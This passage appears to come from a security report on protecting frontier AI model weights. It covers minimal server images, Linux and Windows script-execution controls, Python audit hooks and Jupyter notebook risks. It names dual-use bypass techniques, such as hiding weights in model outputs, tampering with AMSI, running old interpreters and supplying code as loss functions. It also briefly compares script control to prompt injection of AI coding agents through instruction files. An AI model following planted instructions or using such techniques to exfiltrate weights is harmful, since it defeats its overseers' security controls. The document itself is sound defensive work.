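A research image and an inference image can both run the same language model, but the research image might contain 1,500 program files, including every kind of tool in the table. The inference image, which is used only to answer requests, might contain five: the compiled model server, a health check and a few helpers for the graphics processors. These are rough estimates, and a real image could differ a good deal.

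Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the model server to run a little code inside it. In the research image, that code can start a shell, search for credentials with Python and try to upload the weights with the cloud storage client. The inference image has no shell or storage client, so the intruder has to do everything from inside the model server, which is harder and more likely to crash it. Any attempt to launch another program is also easy to notice.

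The smaller image doesn't make the weights safe. The model server has them in memory and must be able to send answers out, so code inside it could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Only a limit on outgoing data or a sandbox around the server addresses that. The host also needs its unneeded tools removed, because an intruder who breaks out of a minimal container onto a fully equipped host gets all the tools back.

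File counts can also be a misleading measure of how many tools an intruder could use. BusyBox, which many small Linux images include, packs a shell, file-transfer tools and many other commands into a single program, so an image that looks minimal may still contain much of what an intruder needs. Many model servers depend on Python, and a company that can't replace such a server with a compiled one can at least remove the shell and package installer, make the file system read-only and block outside connections.

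Engineers build the smaller image by compiling the server in a full image and copying only the finished files across. Researchers can keep the full image for their experiments, so the extra work falls mainly on the staff who run the service, who have to maintain a second image and diagnose faults without their usual tools. Kubernetes lets administrators attach a temporary container with debugging tools to a running server. This helps in an outage, but intruders could also use those tools while the container is attached. On a server with frontier weights, a second person should approve each use, and the temporary container should shut down automatically after a fixed time.

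## Making Linux interpreters ask before they run a script

A company that can't remove Python from a machine can still try to control which scripts Python runs. Since Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, an interpreter can pass an open script to the kernel to check whether the user would be allowed to execute that file directly. If the interpreter refuses to run scripts that fail this check, `sh script.sh` fails whenever `./script.sh` would.

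This works only if the interpreter's developers have changed it to check with the kernel before running a script, and the kernel cannot force the interpreter to refuse a script that fails the check.

### How the check works

Suppose a user runs `python train.py` with a version of Python that makes the check:

1. The Linux kernel checks Python's own program file and starts it.
2. Python opens `train.py` and receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file.
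3. Python passes the descriptor to execveat, a system call that normally starts a program, and adds the flag AT_EXECVE_CHECK. The flag tells the kernel to do its checks and then stop.
4. The kernel returns zero if it would allow the file to execute. Otherwise it returns the error that a real attempt would have produced.
5. Python reads the script through the same descriptor and runs it, or refuses.

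In C, the request in step 3 takes one line:

```
execveat(fd, "", argv, envp, AT_EMPTY_PATH | AT_EXECVE_CHECK)
```

With an empty path and `AT_EMPTY_PATH`, the kernel checks the file already open on descriptor `fd` instead of looking one up by name.

Looking up the script by name would leave a gap between the check and the moment Python opens the file. An attacker who can write to the folder could use that gap to replace an approved script with a different file. A file descriptor keeps referring to the file that Python opened, even if another file takes its name. For this reason, the Linux developer Kees Cook wanted an earlier design to accept only descriptors (Cook, 2022, *[GIT PULL] Add trusted_for(2) (was O_MAYEXEC)*). The final version also accepts paths, so an interpreter's developers can still leave this gap.

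Before approving a script, the kernel checks the file's execute permission, any ban on execution from its storage volume, and the rules of security modules such as SELinux. Microsoft's IPE, another of these modules, could previously check the interpreter but not the script. Huang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/2] ipe*, extended it to scripts that an interpreter submits for checking, and Linux merged the change that December.

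The check enforces whatever policy the system sets, and on an ordinary Linux machine, users can give their own files execute permission. An intruder using a researcher's account could therefore approve a malicious script with one command. A simple remedy is to forbid execution on every volume that users can write to, and to keep approved scripts on a volume they can't change. File-integrity systems such as IMA and dm-verity can also verify that the contents are the approved ones.

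### The two settings

Refusing unapproved scripts everywhere would break many machines, so Linux lets administrators choose where to enforce the answer. It has two settings for this, which belong to a group of process settings called securebits:

- **SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE** tells an interpreter to run a file only if the check succeeds.
- **SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE** tells it to refuse commands that a user types at a prompt or passes as an argument.

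A login manager, service manager or container runtime can turn these on before it starts a session or job, and every process started from there inherits them. Each setting has a lock that prevents later changes. The Linux kernel documentation recommends locking them everywhere except in test environments, and gives a use for each combination:

| Restrict files | Deny interactive | What the interpreter does | Suggested use |
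|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs every script and command | The default, for systems that trust everyone |
| On | Off | Refuses files that fail the check but accepts typed commands | Semi-restricted user sessions, to prevent accidental runs of malicious scripts |
| Off | On | Runs every script file but refuses typed commands | Services without interactive users, where another system verifies the scripts but file permissions aren't ready |
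| On | On | Refuses both | System services that should run only trusted scripts, even for untrusted users |

With both settings off, a cooperating interpreter still makes the check but ignores the result. Administrators can log these checks to see which scripts would fail before blocking any.

With `python < script.py`, standard input is a file, so Python can check it. If another program pipes text into Python, there is no reliable way to tell where the text came from. Salaün (2024), in *[PATCH v23 0/8] Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, therefore wants secure systems to be able to refuse piped code, as well as code passed in command-line arguments or typed at the Python prompt.

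### What this means for a researcher's session

A researcher's interactive session can use file restriction but not the ban on interactive commands. The ban would disable the Python prompt, which a lot of exploratory work depends on, and break job launchers and coding agents that pass code as arguments.

File restriction alone can stop a researcher from accidentally running a malicious script in a downloads folder, but an intruder with the researcher's password can still paste the same script into the interpreter's prompt.

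Enforcement also gets in the way of ordinary work. If home directories forbid execution, a researcher's new script won't run until somebody moves it to an approved volume. Salaün acknowledges in *Closing the script execution control gap* (2024) that developers may need to write and run their own scripts. He wrote in an earlier comment in *O_MAYEXEC*, under the username l0kod (2020), that such enforcement doesn't make sense on every system, "especially developers' ones".

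Scheduled jobs and weight servers are better candidates because they can run the same approved scripts every time with both settings on. A company can also build its own Python that enforces both rules regardless of the settings. The documentation suggests this for hardened systems and self-contained container images, as long as something else ensures that every legitimate file will pass. This is probably the better choice for a weight server, since nobody has to remember to turn the settings on.

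Python modules often lack execute permission because they have never needed it. If Python checks imports as well as the main script, the team has to mark all the modules as executable when it builds such an image. For the fine-tuning job described earlier, that would be about 3,000 modules.

### From CLIP OS to Linux 6.14

The idea comes from CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux from the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Its developers modified Bash, Perl, Python, Java and other interpreters, and Salaün reports that the original implementation was in use for more than a decade.

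Salaün proposed the idea for Linux in general in December 2018. The original design had interpreters add a flag, O_MAYEXEC, when they opened a script. Grubb (2019), in *[PATCH v2 0/5] Add support for O_MAYEXEC*, called this "only a gentleman's handshake", because a program that leaves out the flag never triggers the check. Grubb also showed that an ordinary user could load a library into a program to strip flags from its system calls. Salaün's remedy is the library check described earlier, which would stop an unapproved library from loading.

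Other developers disagreed about where in Linux the check belonged. *trusted_for() bounces off the merge window* (Edge, 2022) recounts how Al Viro, who maintained the file system layer, objected to putting it in the call that opens files. Salaün next tried a call for testing permissions, but Viro disliked that too and suggested a new system call. Salaün wrote one named trusted_for. The proposal had reached its 18th version when Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over Linux, refused to merge it: "for WHAT? WHO TRUSTS? WHY?" (Torvalds, 2022, *[GIT PULL] Add trusted_for(2) (was O_MAYEXEC)*).

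In 2024 Salaün moved the check to execveat, where it could reuse the kernel's existing rules for execution. The 23rd version came out in December, and Cook (2025), in *[GIT PULL] AT_EXECVE_CHECK introduction for v6.14-rc1*, submitted it the following month. Torvalds merged it a week later.

### Which software makes the check

By late 2026, the kernel let interpreters check whether a script was allowed to run, and both IMA and IPE could apply their policies to scripts through this check. Examples of interpreters that use it are hard to find. The 2026 documentation for Linux 7.1 still refers developers to a toy interpreter called inc. For Python, Salaün offered a proof of concept written for an earlier version of the check. The CLIP OS interpreters used the old O_MAYEXEC design.

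C libraries also matter because they include the dynamic linker, which loads shared libraries into a program. Weimer (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec*, expects dynamic linkers to need the check for everything they load. ChromeOS already has its own test in glibc, the most common C library on Linux, to refuse certain libraries from volumes that forbid execution. But glibc doesn't report that test to the kernel, so the kernel applies none of its other rules and logs nothing.

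Some general-purpose distributions no longer set execute permission on most shared libraries, according to a message in the *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec* discussion. Enforcing the check on those distributions would block libraries that ordinary programs need.

An administrator should assume that a standard Python, Bash or glibc does not make the check until a test shows that it does. Interpreters are easy to test. The administrator creates a harmless script without execute permission, turns on file restriction and runs the script through each interpreter on the machine. Any interpreter that runs the script does not make the check. The Linux source code includes a small program, set-exec, that starts a command with the settings turned on.

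The test has to cover every interpreter, because a single one that skips it can still run unapproved scripts. Many Linux machines have Perl, for example, even if no researcher uses it. Edge expected that many less common tools would need changes, and that some developers would resist or lose interest. A company can reduce the number of tools that need changes by removing interpreters it doesn't need.

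A reader of the Linux news site LWN raised a related objection in *Comments on "From O_MAYEXEC to trusted_for()"* (2020). The reader asked why somebody who controls a shell well enough to get around Python's check wouldn't just use the shell. That is hard to answer on a research machine with an open prompt. The check is more useful on a service where an attacker can save a file or change a file name but doesn't yet have a shell, because refusing the script could stop the attack before any of the attacker's code runs.

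### Scripts that change after approval

A descriptor ensures that Python reads the same file it checked, but another process with write permission could still change the file's contents after the check. Python may then run the changed code. When a user executes a script directly, Linux prevents this by blocking other processes from opening the file for writing.

Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed giving interpreters the same protection through a new flag, O_DENY_WRITE, which would let an interpreter block changes to a script while reading it. Christian Brauner, another Linux developer, rejected the flag because programs could use it to make arbitrary files unwritable, which would probably break other software. He wanted the problem solved in the interpreters.

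It was hard to ensure that an interpreter ran the same text that had been checked. Aleksa Sarai of SUSE suggested that the interpreter could map the script into its memory as a private copy. Andy Lutomirski tried this in Python, changed the file and saw the new text appear in the supposedly private copy. Salaün said that copying the text into a buffer doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the file might change between the check and the copy. He soon abandoned the proposal.

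Lutomirski also doubted that a sensible policy would need the flag. If approved scripts are on a read-only volume, nobody can change them between the check and the read. If a volume is both writable and executable, an intruder can save a new script there instead of racing to change an approved one. The race matters mainly when a system approves individual files by hash or signature but leaves them writable. A company can avoid it by building approved scripts into a read-only image.

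### Python's audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python has had its own way to monitor code, called audit hooks, which PEP 578 proposed. An audit hook is a function that Python calls before certain sensitive operations, such as importing a module, executing text as code, opening a file, starting another program or making a network connection. The hook receives the name of the operation and some details, such as the file or address, and can log them or raise an error to stop the operation.

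PEP 578 also added `io.open_code`, a function for opening files that Python is about to run. By default it only opens the file, but a company can replace it with a stricter version that has the kernel check the file first. Salaün, in *[RFC PATCH v19 0/5] Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, suggests using the function to monitor files that a script tries to execute. Python's import system also uses it, so it can cover modules that a check on the main script would miss.

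spython is a prototype that shows how to build a more restricted Python from these parts. It replaces the usual `python` program with one that installs its hooks before any of the user's code runs. Salaün cites it as work towards an interpreter that refuses code in arguments or through a pipe, and the proof of concept for AT_EXECVE_CHECK is a proposed addition to it.

Hooks can't contain hostile code once it is running, because they share its process and memory. A script can load a compiled library whose machine code makes system calls directly, without triggering the hooks. The library can also overwrite the hooks in memory. Banning compiled libraries would stop this, but NumPy and PyTorch depend on them.

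Some events also leave out information that a hook would need. LWN reader NYKevin gave the example of a script that reads a file as ordinary text and then executes the text (*Comments on "From O_MAYEXEC to trusted_for()"*). When the text is executed, Python no longer has a record of which file it came from. NYKevin thought it would be simpler to run Python in a container or virtual machine and rely on that boundary.

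Hooks are still useful for refusing unapproved files and for recording what ordinary research code does. Like other logs, this record should go straight to a separate machine.

### fapolicyd decides when a program opens a file

fapolicyd, a service available for Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Fedora, works without the interpreter's cooperation. When a program tries to open or execute a file, the Linux kernel pauses the request until fapolicyd allows or refuses it. fapolicyd normally trusts files installed by the system's package manager, plus any that an administrator adds. Its rules can also depend on the type of file, so it can refuse access to an untrusted file that looks like Python code.

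This makes fapolicyd more practical for a company that needs to control scripts now, with the interpreters it already has. But fapolicyd can't detect whether a program will run a file or only display it. A rule that covers all programs can therefore stop researchers from editing their own code, and one that lists specific interpreters will miss any the administrator forgot.

It also has to infer the file type from clues such as the opening lines, so an unusual script could pass as plain text. Running code typed at a prompt or passed as an argument doesn't involve opening a script.

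Packages installed with pip cause extra work because the system's package manager has no record of them. An administrator would have to add PyTorch's files to the trusted list and update the entries after each upgrade. This is manageable on a weight server whose software changes once a month, but it would soon become a full-time job on a research cluster where people install packages every day.

### Code that passes the check

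AT_EXECVE_CHECK helps only if the interpreter recognises a file as code and submits it for checking. Salaün admits that the distinction between code and data is unclear, because an administrator can configure Linux to treat even a picture as executable.

In the O_DENY_WRITE discussion, Lutomirski argued that the check should also have taken into account the format the interpreter expected, because a script that is fine in Python might do something quite different in Bash. Salaün replied that the check was only meant to establish whether the kernel would execute the file.

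Lutomirski compared the problem to attacks on AI models, where displaying an image is very different from following instructions written in it. A general permission to use the image doesn't distinguish between the two. AI coding agents have the same problem with text files. The instruction file that Forever Security found in a Downloads folder worked much like a script for the agent, but there is no obvious reason for an agent to check with the kernel before following instructions in plain English.

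Shared libraries leave another gap. While reviewing the 2024 version, Jeff Xu of Google pointed out that a process can map a library into memory itself, bypassing the dynamic linker's check. Salaün answered that an attacker who can do this is already running code on the machine, which is too late for script control. Blocking it would take separate restrictions on executable memory. His answer is reasonable for a locked-down service, but an intruder who logs in to a machine with an open Python prompt can run code immediately.

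An approved script can still run unapproved code if it evaluates text it receives. Salaün lists this as a limitation and leaves it to scripts to handle untrusted input safely. Suppose a company approves a script that measures a model's performance and accepts the loss function as text, so researchers can try new ones without another review. The script and all its modules pass the check, but whoever supplies the text chooses what code runs alongside the weights. RAND's example showed that a loss function alone can be enough to extract the weights.

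Reviewers therefore need to look for places where a script turns input into code, including where it loads pickle files without protection. The script could offer a fixed list of approved loss functions. Researchers who want to try a new one would then have to wait for a review or test it on a machine that doesn't hold frontier weights.

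## Enforcing script rules on Windows workstations

Frontier weights usually sit on Linux servers, but some of the people who manage or use those servers work on Windows laptops, which can hold SSH keys, cloud credentials and open sessions that lead to the weights. Dower (2017) warned in *PEP 551*, a since-withdrawn guide to running Python securely, that even someone with only ordinary rights on a developer's machine may be able to reach production machines through the normal channels for deploying software.

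Windows has also enforced script rules the longest. Microsoft's *WLDP_HOST_INFORMATION structure (wldp.h)* dates the system's first script check to Windows 8, released in 2012, more than twelve years before Linux had an equivalent.

### How PowerShell checks a script

The current Windows allowlist is App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC). It checks program files at launch and applies the same policy to scripts run by interpreters that support it. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business*, script enforcement is on by default, but the interpreter itself must block disallowed scripts.

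PowerShell, the command shell and scripting language that Windows administrators use most, has the most developed version of the check. Suppose an administrator runs a script with PowerShell 7.3 or later on a recent version of Windows 11:

1. PowerShell opens the script and passes the open file to App Control through a function called WldpCanExecuteFile.
2. App Control compares the file with the policy. If a rule depends on a signature, the policy must allow the signer and the machine must trust the root certificate behind the signature.
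3. App Control returns one of three answers (allowed, blocked or sandbox required) and logs it.
4. PowerShell runs an allowed script with the full language and refuses a blocked one. If the answer is "sandbox required", it runs the script in Constrained Language Mode, which limits what the script can do.

As on Linux, passing the open file prevents an attacker from swapping in another one after the check. Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteFile function (wldp.h)* tells developers not to reuse an approval after closing the file. The wider Windows interface also covers code held in memory or arriving in a stream, while the Linux check accepts only regular files.

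Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version built into Windows, uses an older function that cannot return a "blocked" result for individual scripts, so it runs every unapproved script in Constrained Language Mode.

This middle option also helps with the interactive prompt. A Linux administrator has to choose between an open prompt and no prompt, but PowerShell can keep the prompt and restrict it. Approved modules called from the restricted prompt still run with the full language, so a company can put the powerful operations its administrators need into signed modules and restrict everything they type. Some calls will fail because PowerShell doesn't always convert a value entered at the prompt into the more complex type a module expects.

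The policy must also allow any other modules that these modules load. Each module must list the functions it exports by name, because a wildcard could expose internal functions to an untrusted script. PowerShell also blocks attempts to merge two scripts with different levels of trust, since the untrusted script would gain access to the other's functions (Microsoft, 2018).

### What Constrained Language Mode removes

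Microsoft designed the mode for Windows RT, a version of Windows for ARM devices that ran only apps Microsoft had signed and certified (SID-500's *PowerShell Security* (2023)). The mode keeps PowerShell's built-in commands and most of the language. It mainly restricts access to .NET, Microsoft's large library of ready-made code, as Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* sets out:

| Feature | In Constrained Language Mode |
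|---|---|
| Loops, variables, functions and most built-in commands | Available |
| .NET types on an approved list | Available |
| Other .NET types | A script can't create them, call their methods or change their properties |
| Add-Type, a command that compiles or loads .NET code | Blocked |
| COM objects, which let a script control other software | Only approved ones |
| New classes | Blocked |
| Running text as code | Available, but the text runs under the same limits |

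Without these restrictions, a script could get around the binary allowlist. It could use Add-Type to compile a few lines of C#, call Windows functions directly, and load a library of machine code into memory without saving it as a file. The launch check would cover only PowerShell itself. Microsoft says Constrained Language Mode essentially prevents PowerShell from loading libraries this way.

The last row covers approved scripts that evaluate text they receive. On a locked-down machine, PowerShell's command for running text runs it in Constrained Language Mode, so the script keeps its capabilities without giving them to whoever supplies the text.

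The mode does much less to protect files. A constrained script can still use built-in commands to read any file the user can read and send it to a web address. An unapproved script could therefore steal an SSH key from a researcher's home directory without calling .NET directly. Preventing this requires storing the key where scripts can't read it, such as on a hardware token, or limiting the laptop's network connections.

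Only a system-wide policy enforces the mode. Some administrators used to turn the mode on with an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit when they start. Microsoft (2017) advised against relying on this because an attacker can easily change the variable.

### Scanning scripts with AMSI

Windows has a second mechanism, the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which lets a program send text to the machine's antivirus software just before running it. Many malicious scripts arrive as scrambled text with a short decoder, so a scan of the downloaded file may find nothing recognisable. The decoder has to restore the real script before PowerShell can run it, and AMSI takes advantage of that:

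1. PowerShell runs the decoder, which produces a second script.
2. Before running the second script, PowerShell passes its text to the antivirus engine.
3. The engine compares the text with what it knows about malware and returns a verdict.
4. PowerShell runs the script or refuses.

If the second script contains another scrambled script, PowerShell sends that one for scanning too before running it. text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024) describes the moment of scanning as the weakest point in an attack, because the disguise is gone but the code hasn't run yet. In practice only some of the disguise is gone, because an attacker can still write the final script in an unfamiliar way or split its work into steps that look harmless one at a time. According to Microsoft, PowerShell 7.3 also sends the scanning engine each .NET method call that a script makes.

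AMSI detects known or suspicious code, while App Control blocks any code that nobody approved. A harmless script that a researcher wrote this morning passes AMSI but fails the allowlist. So does a new script written to copy one company's credentials, if it doesn't resemble earlier malware. Model weights are likely to attract attackers with the resources to write such a script. Dower's guide recommends approving trusted code in advance, for example by signing it, and using a malware scanner where that isn't possible.

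### Which interpreters cooperate

Microsoft has built the App Control check into several of its own interpreters, but they respond to an unapproved script in different ways.

| Interpreter | What it does with an unapproved script |
|---|---|
| PowerShell | Runs it in Constrained Language Mode or refuses it |
| Windows Script Host (VBScript and JScript) | Refuses it |
| mshta.exe, which runs small applications written in HTML | Refuses all code, approved or not |
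| cmd.exe, the old command prompt | Runs it, though App Control still checks any program it starts |
| Standard Python | Runs it |
| Standard Node.js | Runs it |

Microsoft warns that a policy that allows a non-cooperating interpreter implicitly allows every script the interpreter runs. AMSI doesn't help with Python or Perl scripts, because it doesn't support either language.

**Python** could make the check through `io.open_code`, but a company has to build its own version of Python that passes each file to App Control. Python developers Steve Dower and Christian Heimes pointed to sample code for this in a 2019 talk, *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*. Heimes (2020) wrote that the default interpreter's behavior could not change because existing programs depend on it, and described plans for a separate, restricted interpreter.

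Speed isn't an obstacle to checking every Python module. Dower (2018) reported in *PEP 578* that most benchmarks ran between 5 percent faster and 5 percent slower with the audit points added but no hooks attached. The checks would add some time at start-up, but probably not much compared with a training run.

Even a Python that makes the check would need other controls for some code, such as code in pickle files. Dower left these files out of `io.open_code`, reasoning that code in them is generally malicious rather than something the user meant to run. Python instead raises a separate audit event when it looks up a function named in a pickle file. The prototype spython blocks that lookup by default, which would also stop many older PyTorch models from loading.

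**Node.js**, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, came closer to official support. In August 2024 a Microsoft engineer proposed a change that would make Node.js check each module with App Control before loading it (rdw-msft, 2024, *src*). An administrator would have to turn the check on in the policy, and a second setting would disable the interactive prompt and code passed as an argument. The draft documentation, Node.js' *Code Integrity*, calls the feature an extra safety belt, "not a strict security boundary", because Node.js trusts all the code it runs.

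The proposal then stalled. A reviewer asked whether the change covered all the ways JavaScript can turn text into code, and a Node.js maintainer who tried it in 2025 found the Windows policy hard to set up. That November, the project's security team noted that a file could change after it was checked but before it was used, and took the proposal off the agenda as stale (Node.js, 2025).

### Microsoft's block list and its cost to developers

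Many companies allow everything Microsoft has signed, since Windows wouldn't work otherwise. Some of those programs can run code that App Control doesn't check, so Microsoft publishes a list of programs to block unless a company needs them. According to Microsoft, Australia's government requires this blocklist at the top two of the three maturity levels in its Essential Eight security standard.

The list inconveniences anyone who writes software. The May 2022 version in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) includes debuggers, dotnet.exe, which builds and runs .NET programs, and bash.exe, which opens a Linux environment inside Windows. Machine learning staff may well use that environment because many of their tools are made for Linux. Each exception for a developer restores a way to run unapproved code on a machine that may also hold cluster credentials.

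Microsoft's advice on PowerShell is inconsistent. In March 2025 it recommended blocking PowerShell, along with the build tool MSBuild and Windows Script Host, unless the business absolutely needs them. In its antivirus documentation, however, Microsoft advises companies not to disable PowerShell to stop malware, because so much administration depends on it. On an administrator's machine, constraining PowerShell makes more sense than removing it, because the administrator might switch to a tool that doesn't check scripts at all. Blocking it may be better on an accountant's laptop, once someone has tested what else breaks.

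Script enforcement can also break other security software. Some features of Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's monitoring product, rely on PowerShell scripts and don't work as expected until an administrator adds rules for them. Such problems may explain why customers wanted to introduce the controls in stages. In 2019 Microsoft added proper support for turning script enforcement off, so that IT departments could apply the controls to programs and drivers first.

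A block list also needs upkeep. Old versions of BGInfo, a Microsoft tool that shows system details on the desktop, could be used to bypass App Control, but the latest version is safe. The rule blocking it therefore has to specify a version number, and an error in that number is easy to miss. In July 2025 the security company Varonis reported that a mistyped version number had left a gap in Microsoft's suggested rules for AppLocker, an older Windows allowlist.

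### Known weaknesses and their fixes

Intruders can use old interpreters to avoid protections added in newer ones. Constrained Language Mode arrived with PowerShell 3.0, so an intruder who could start version 2.0 avoided both it and AMSI. Microsoft removed PowerShell 2.0 from Windows 11 version 24H2 in August 2025 and from Windows Server 2025 the following month. On older systems, administrators should remove the component and block any copies of the old engine.

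Interpreters that don't check scripts against the rules are harder to control. The company can remove them, restrict them to the few people who need them, or build versions that make the check.

PowerShell requests AMSI scans from inside its own process, so code running there can tamper with them. Sophos' *AMSI bypasses remain tricks of the malware trade* reports that attackers have tried to disable the scanner for years. Constrained Language Mode makes this much harder because it removes the .NET access that such tampering usually needs. The allowlist thus helps protect the scanner, and companies get more from using both than from AMSI alone.

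Updates can break enforcement without anyone changing the policy. Patch My PC, which makes update management software, tested the same default AppLocker rules on two versions of Windows 11 and found that PowerShell scripts ran in Constrained Language Mode on 23H2 but with the full language on 24H2. Putting back an older copy of one PowerShell library restored the restriction. The company found that the new version called WldpCanExecuteFile before checking the older policy settings.

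This was a test of AppLocker, not App Control, and Microsoft now gives AppLocker only security fixes. It is still some of the clearest public evidence on how script enforcement performs, because it compares the same rules before and after an update. Figures on how many real intrusions App Control stops are much harder to find, so a company has to rely on its own tests and should run a harmless unapproved script after every Windows or PowerShell update. Audit mode can also disrupt work. Although it is meant only to record what a policy would block, it still constrains the interactive PowerShell prompt and stops mshta.exe from running any code.

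### Why Python is harder than PowerShell

Microsoft makes Windows, PowerShell and the antivirus software that comes with them, so it could add the check to the operating system, change PowerShell to use it, and decide which old scripts would stop working on locked-down machines. Python's developers have to support several operating systems and millions of existing programs. A Microsoft engineer had already written the code for Node.js, but Microsoft couldn't decide on its own to include it.

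Python also lacks a safe middle option like Constrained Language Mode, so a company can make it block a script but can't rely on it to run an untrusted one safely. Dower notes that every past attempt to build a sandbox inside Python has failed, because ordinary Python needs the same features that a sandbox has to remove. For example, removing the ability to turn text into code would also stop Python from importing modules from source. PowerShell scripts can do a lot with only built-in commands, but a machine learning script can't load PyTorch without compiled libraries.

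An AI company controls both the Python it installs and the policy on its laptops, so it could follow Microsoft's example on a small scale and build a Python that makes the App Control check and refuses code typed at a prompt or passed as an argument. Windows lets a publisher list the hashes of many files in one signed catalogue, so the company wouldn't have to sign thousands of modules separately. This approach is practical for an internal administration tool that changes once a month, but a researcher who edits code all day would need a new catalogue after every edit.

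For most researchers, it is easier to keep Python off the Windows laptop and run it on a remote research machine. App Control can then apply strict rules to the laptop without interrupting experiments. This better protects the credentials on the laptop, but an intruder who takes over the researcher's open session can still run Python on the remote machine.

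## Running notebooks without leaving an open door to arbitrary code

Researchers who run Python on a remote machine often use a notebook, which they open in a web browser. The most common notebook software is Jupyter. A researcher can load a large data set once, then try small pieces of code on it and see each result within seconds. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) calls these short feedback cycles essential for exploring data.

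A notebook is harder to control than a script, because its code reaches Python as a message instead of a file.

### What happens when a researcher runs a cell

Jupyter has three main parts. The browser shows the notebook, which consists of blocks called cells. The Jupyter server handles logins and files. The notebook kernel is a separate process, usually Python, that runs the code. It is unrelated to the operating-system kernel.

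Project Jupyter's *Messaging in Jupyter* specifies how code travels between them. When a researcher runs a cell:

1. The browser sends the cell's text to the Jupyter server over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions.
2. The server passes the text to the notebook kernel in a message called `execute_request`. The message's `code` field holds the whole cell as one string.
3. The notebook kernel checks the message's signature, using a secret key it shares with the server.
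4. It runs the string in memory, with access to the variables that earlier cells created.
5. It publishes the output on a broadcast channel, and the server forwards it to the browser.

The signature in step 3 shows that the sender had the key. It doesn't show that anyone approved the code.

The operating system checks Python when the notebook kernel starts. It makes no further launch checks as the researcher runs cells, unless a cell starts another program. Checking the notebook file wouldn't help, because the notebook kernel doesn't read it and a researcher can run a cell without saving it. The file also stores notes and results with the code, so each save can change its hash.

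Script enforcement can't control what a notebook runs, because the notebook kernel is approved code that runs whatever text it receives. A company could modify the kernel to enforce the Linux setting that forbids interactive commands, but the kernel would then block every cell. File-based enforcement can therefore only allow or forbid a whole session, so it can't allow a cell that draws a chart while blocking one that copies a model.

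Marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter, saves notebooks as ordinary Python files, which makes a finished notebook easier to review and sign. While a researcher is editing, however, the cells still run as text in a live process.

### What Jupyter's own protections cover

Project Jupyter's developers write in *Security in the Jupyter Server* that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution", and they don't want to limit what a notebook can do. Their protections cover who can use a server and what happens when somebody opens another person's notebook.

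**Tokens and passwords** control who can log in to a Jupyter server. The server generates a random token at startup and prints it in a web address. Anyone who has the address and can reach the server can log in, so pasting it into a chat message shares access to the session. Setting a password turns the token off by default, and an administrator can disable both. An unmodified server accepts connections only from its own machine, according to *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018).

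Jupyter can also give users separate permissions to read, write and execute, but this is off by default, so everyone who logs in can do everything. Turning it on lets a colleague view a notebook without being able to run it. It does little to limit people who need to run code, and Project Jupyter advises treating permission to execute as equivalent to having all the other permissions.

**The trust signature** controls how Jupyter displays a notebook's saved output, but is easy to misread as approval of the code. Saved output, such as charts, can contain JavaScript, which runs in the browser. When a user runs and saves a notebook, the server computes a signature from the contents and a secret key, and stores it in the user's own database. If the signature matches the next time the user opens the notebook, the browser displays the output in full. If not, Jupyter removes unsafe HTML and doesn't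 run the JavaScript.

Users can run a notebook's code cells whether or not the notebook is trusted, and they can mark any notebook as trusted from a menu. An auditor who hears that a company's notebooks are "signed" should therefore ask what the signature covers.

Even the protection for saved output failed several times in 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-42557* describes a flaw in JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface, that let a disguised button in saved output run code with one click. Project Jupyter's *Security releases* announced that version 4.5.7 fixed this flaw and another that let a single click steal the user's login token. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44727* reported that Jupyter Server's tool for converting notebooks could let hostile output run code in the notebook kernel. On an unpatched server, a researcher who only meant to look at a stranger's notebook could therefore run its code.

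### How attackers have used notebooks

Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on Jupyter's weaknesses. For *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, they searched 40,962 code changes in 156 Jupyter repositories for security fixes. They narrowed these to 400 with keywords, then to 62 with a language model and manual checks. Nineteen of the 62 fixes repaired a failed protection, and 14 of those concerned cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Another 17 repaired access control. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because the search could find only changes whose descriptions hinted at security.

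Most of the serious flaws described in 60 vulnerability reports published from 2015 to 2024 also involved web security or access control. Jiang and colleagues found no security problems in notebook documents, but they were classifying ordinary bugs in popular public notebooks, not looking for malicious notebooks. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a notebook from a stranger is safe.

They also found changes that deliberately relaxed security to make Jupyter easier to set up. One suppressed warnings about missing encryption on single-user servers. That may be reasonable on a student's laptop, but it is a risk if somebody copies the settings to a shared cluster.

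*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (Cao, 2024) sorts the threats to supercomputing sites into ransomware, data theft, misconfiguration and the theft of computing time to mine cryptocurrency. The list draws on real attacks and on problems found by the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications and its partners. Cao calls it incomplete and preliminary, and it doesn't establish how common each attack is. The paper's most useful point for defenders is that network monitoring tools struggle to read Jupyter's encrypted WebSocket traffic.

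Good counts of exposed servers are scarce. Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* lists 61 observations of JupyterLab in its industry breakdown, all at technology companies, and 24 observations for each of two flaws fixed in version 4.5.7. These numbers are too small to estimate how many servers are exposed worldwide.

Attackers look for exposed notebooks. Aqua Security put an unprotected Jupyter server on the internet as a decoy and recorded an attacker using it to deploy ransomware. *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes a campaign that used misconfigured notebooks on both Windows and Linux.

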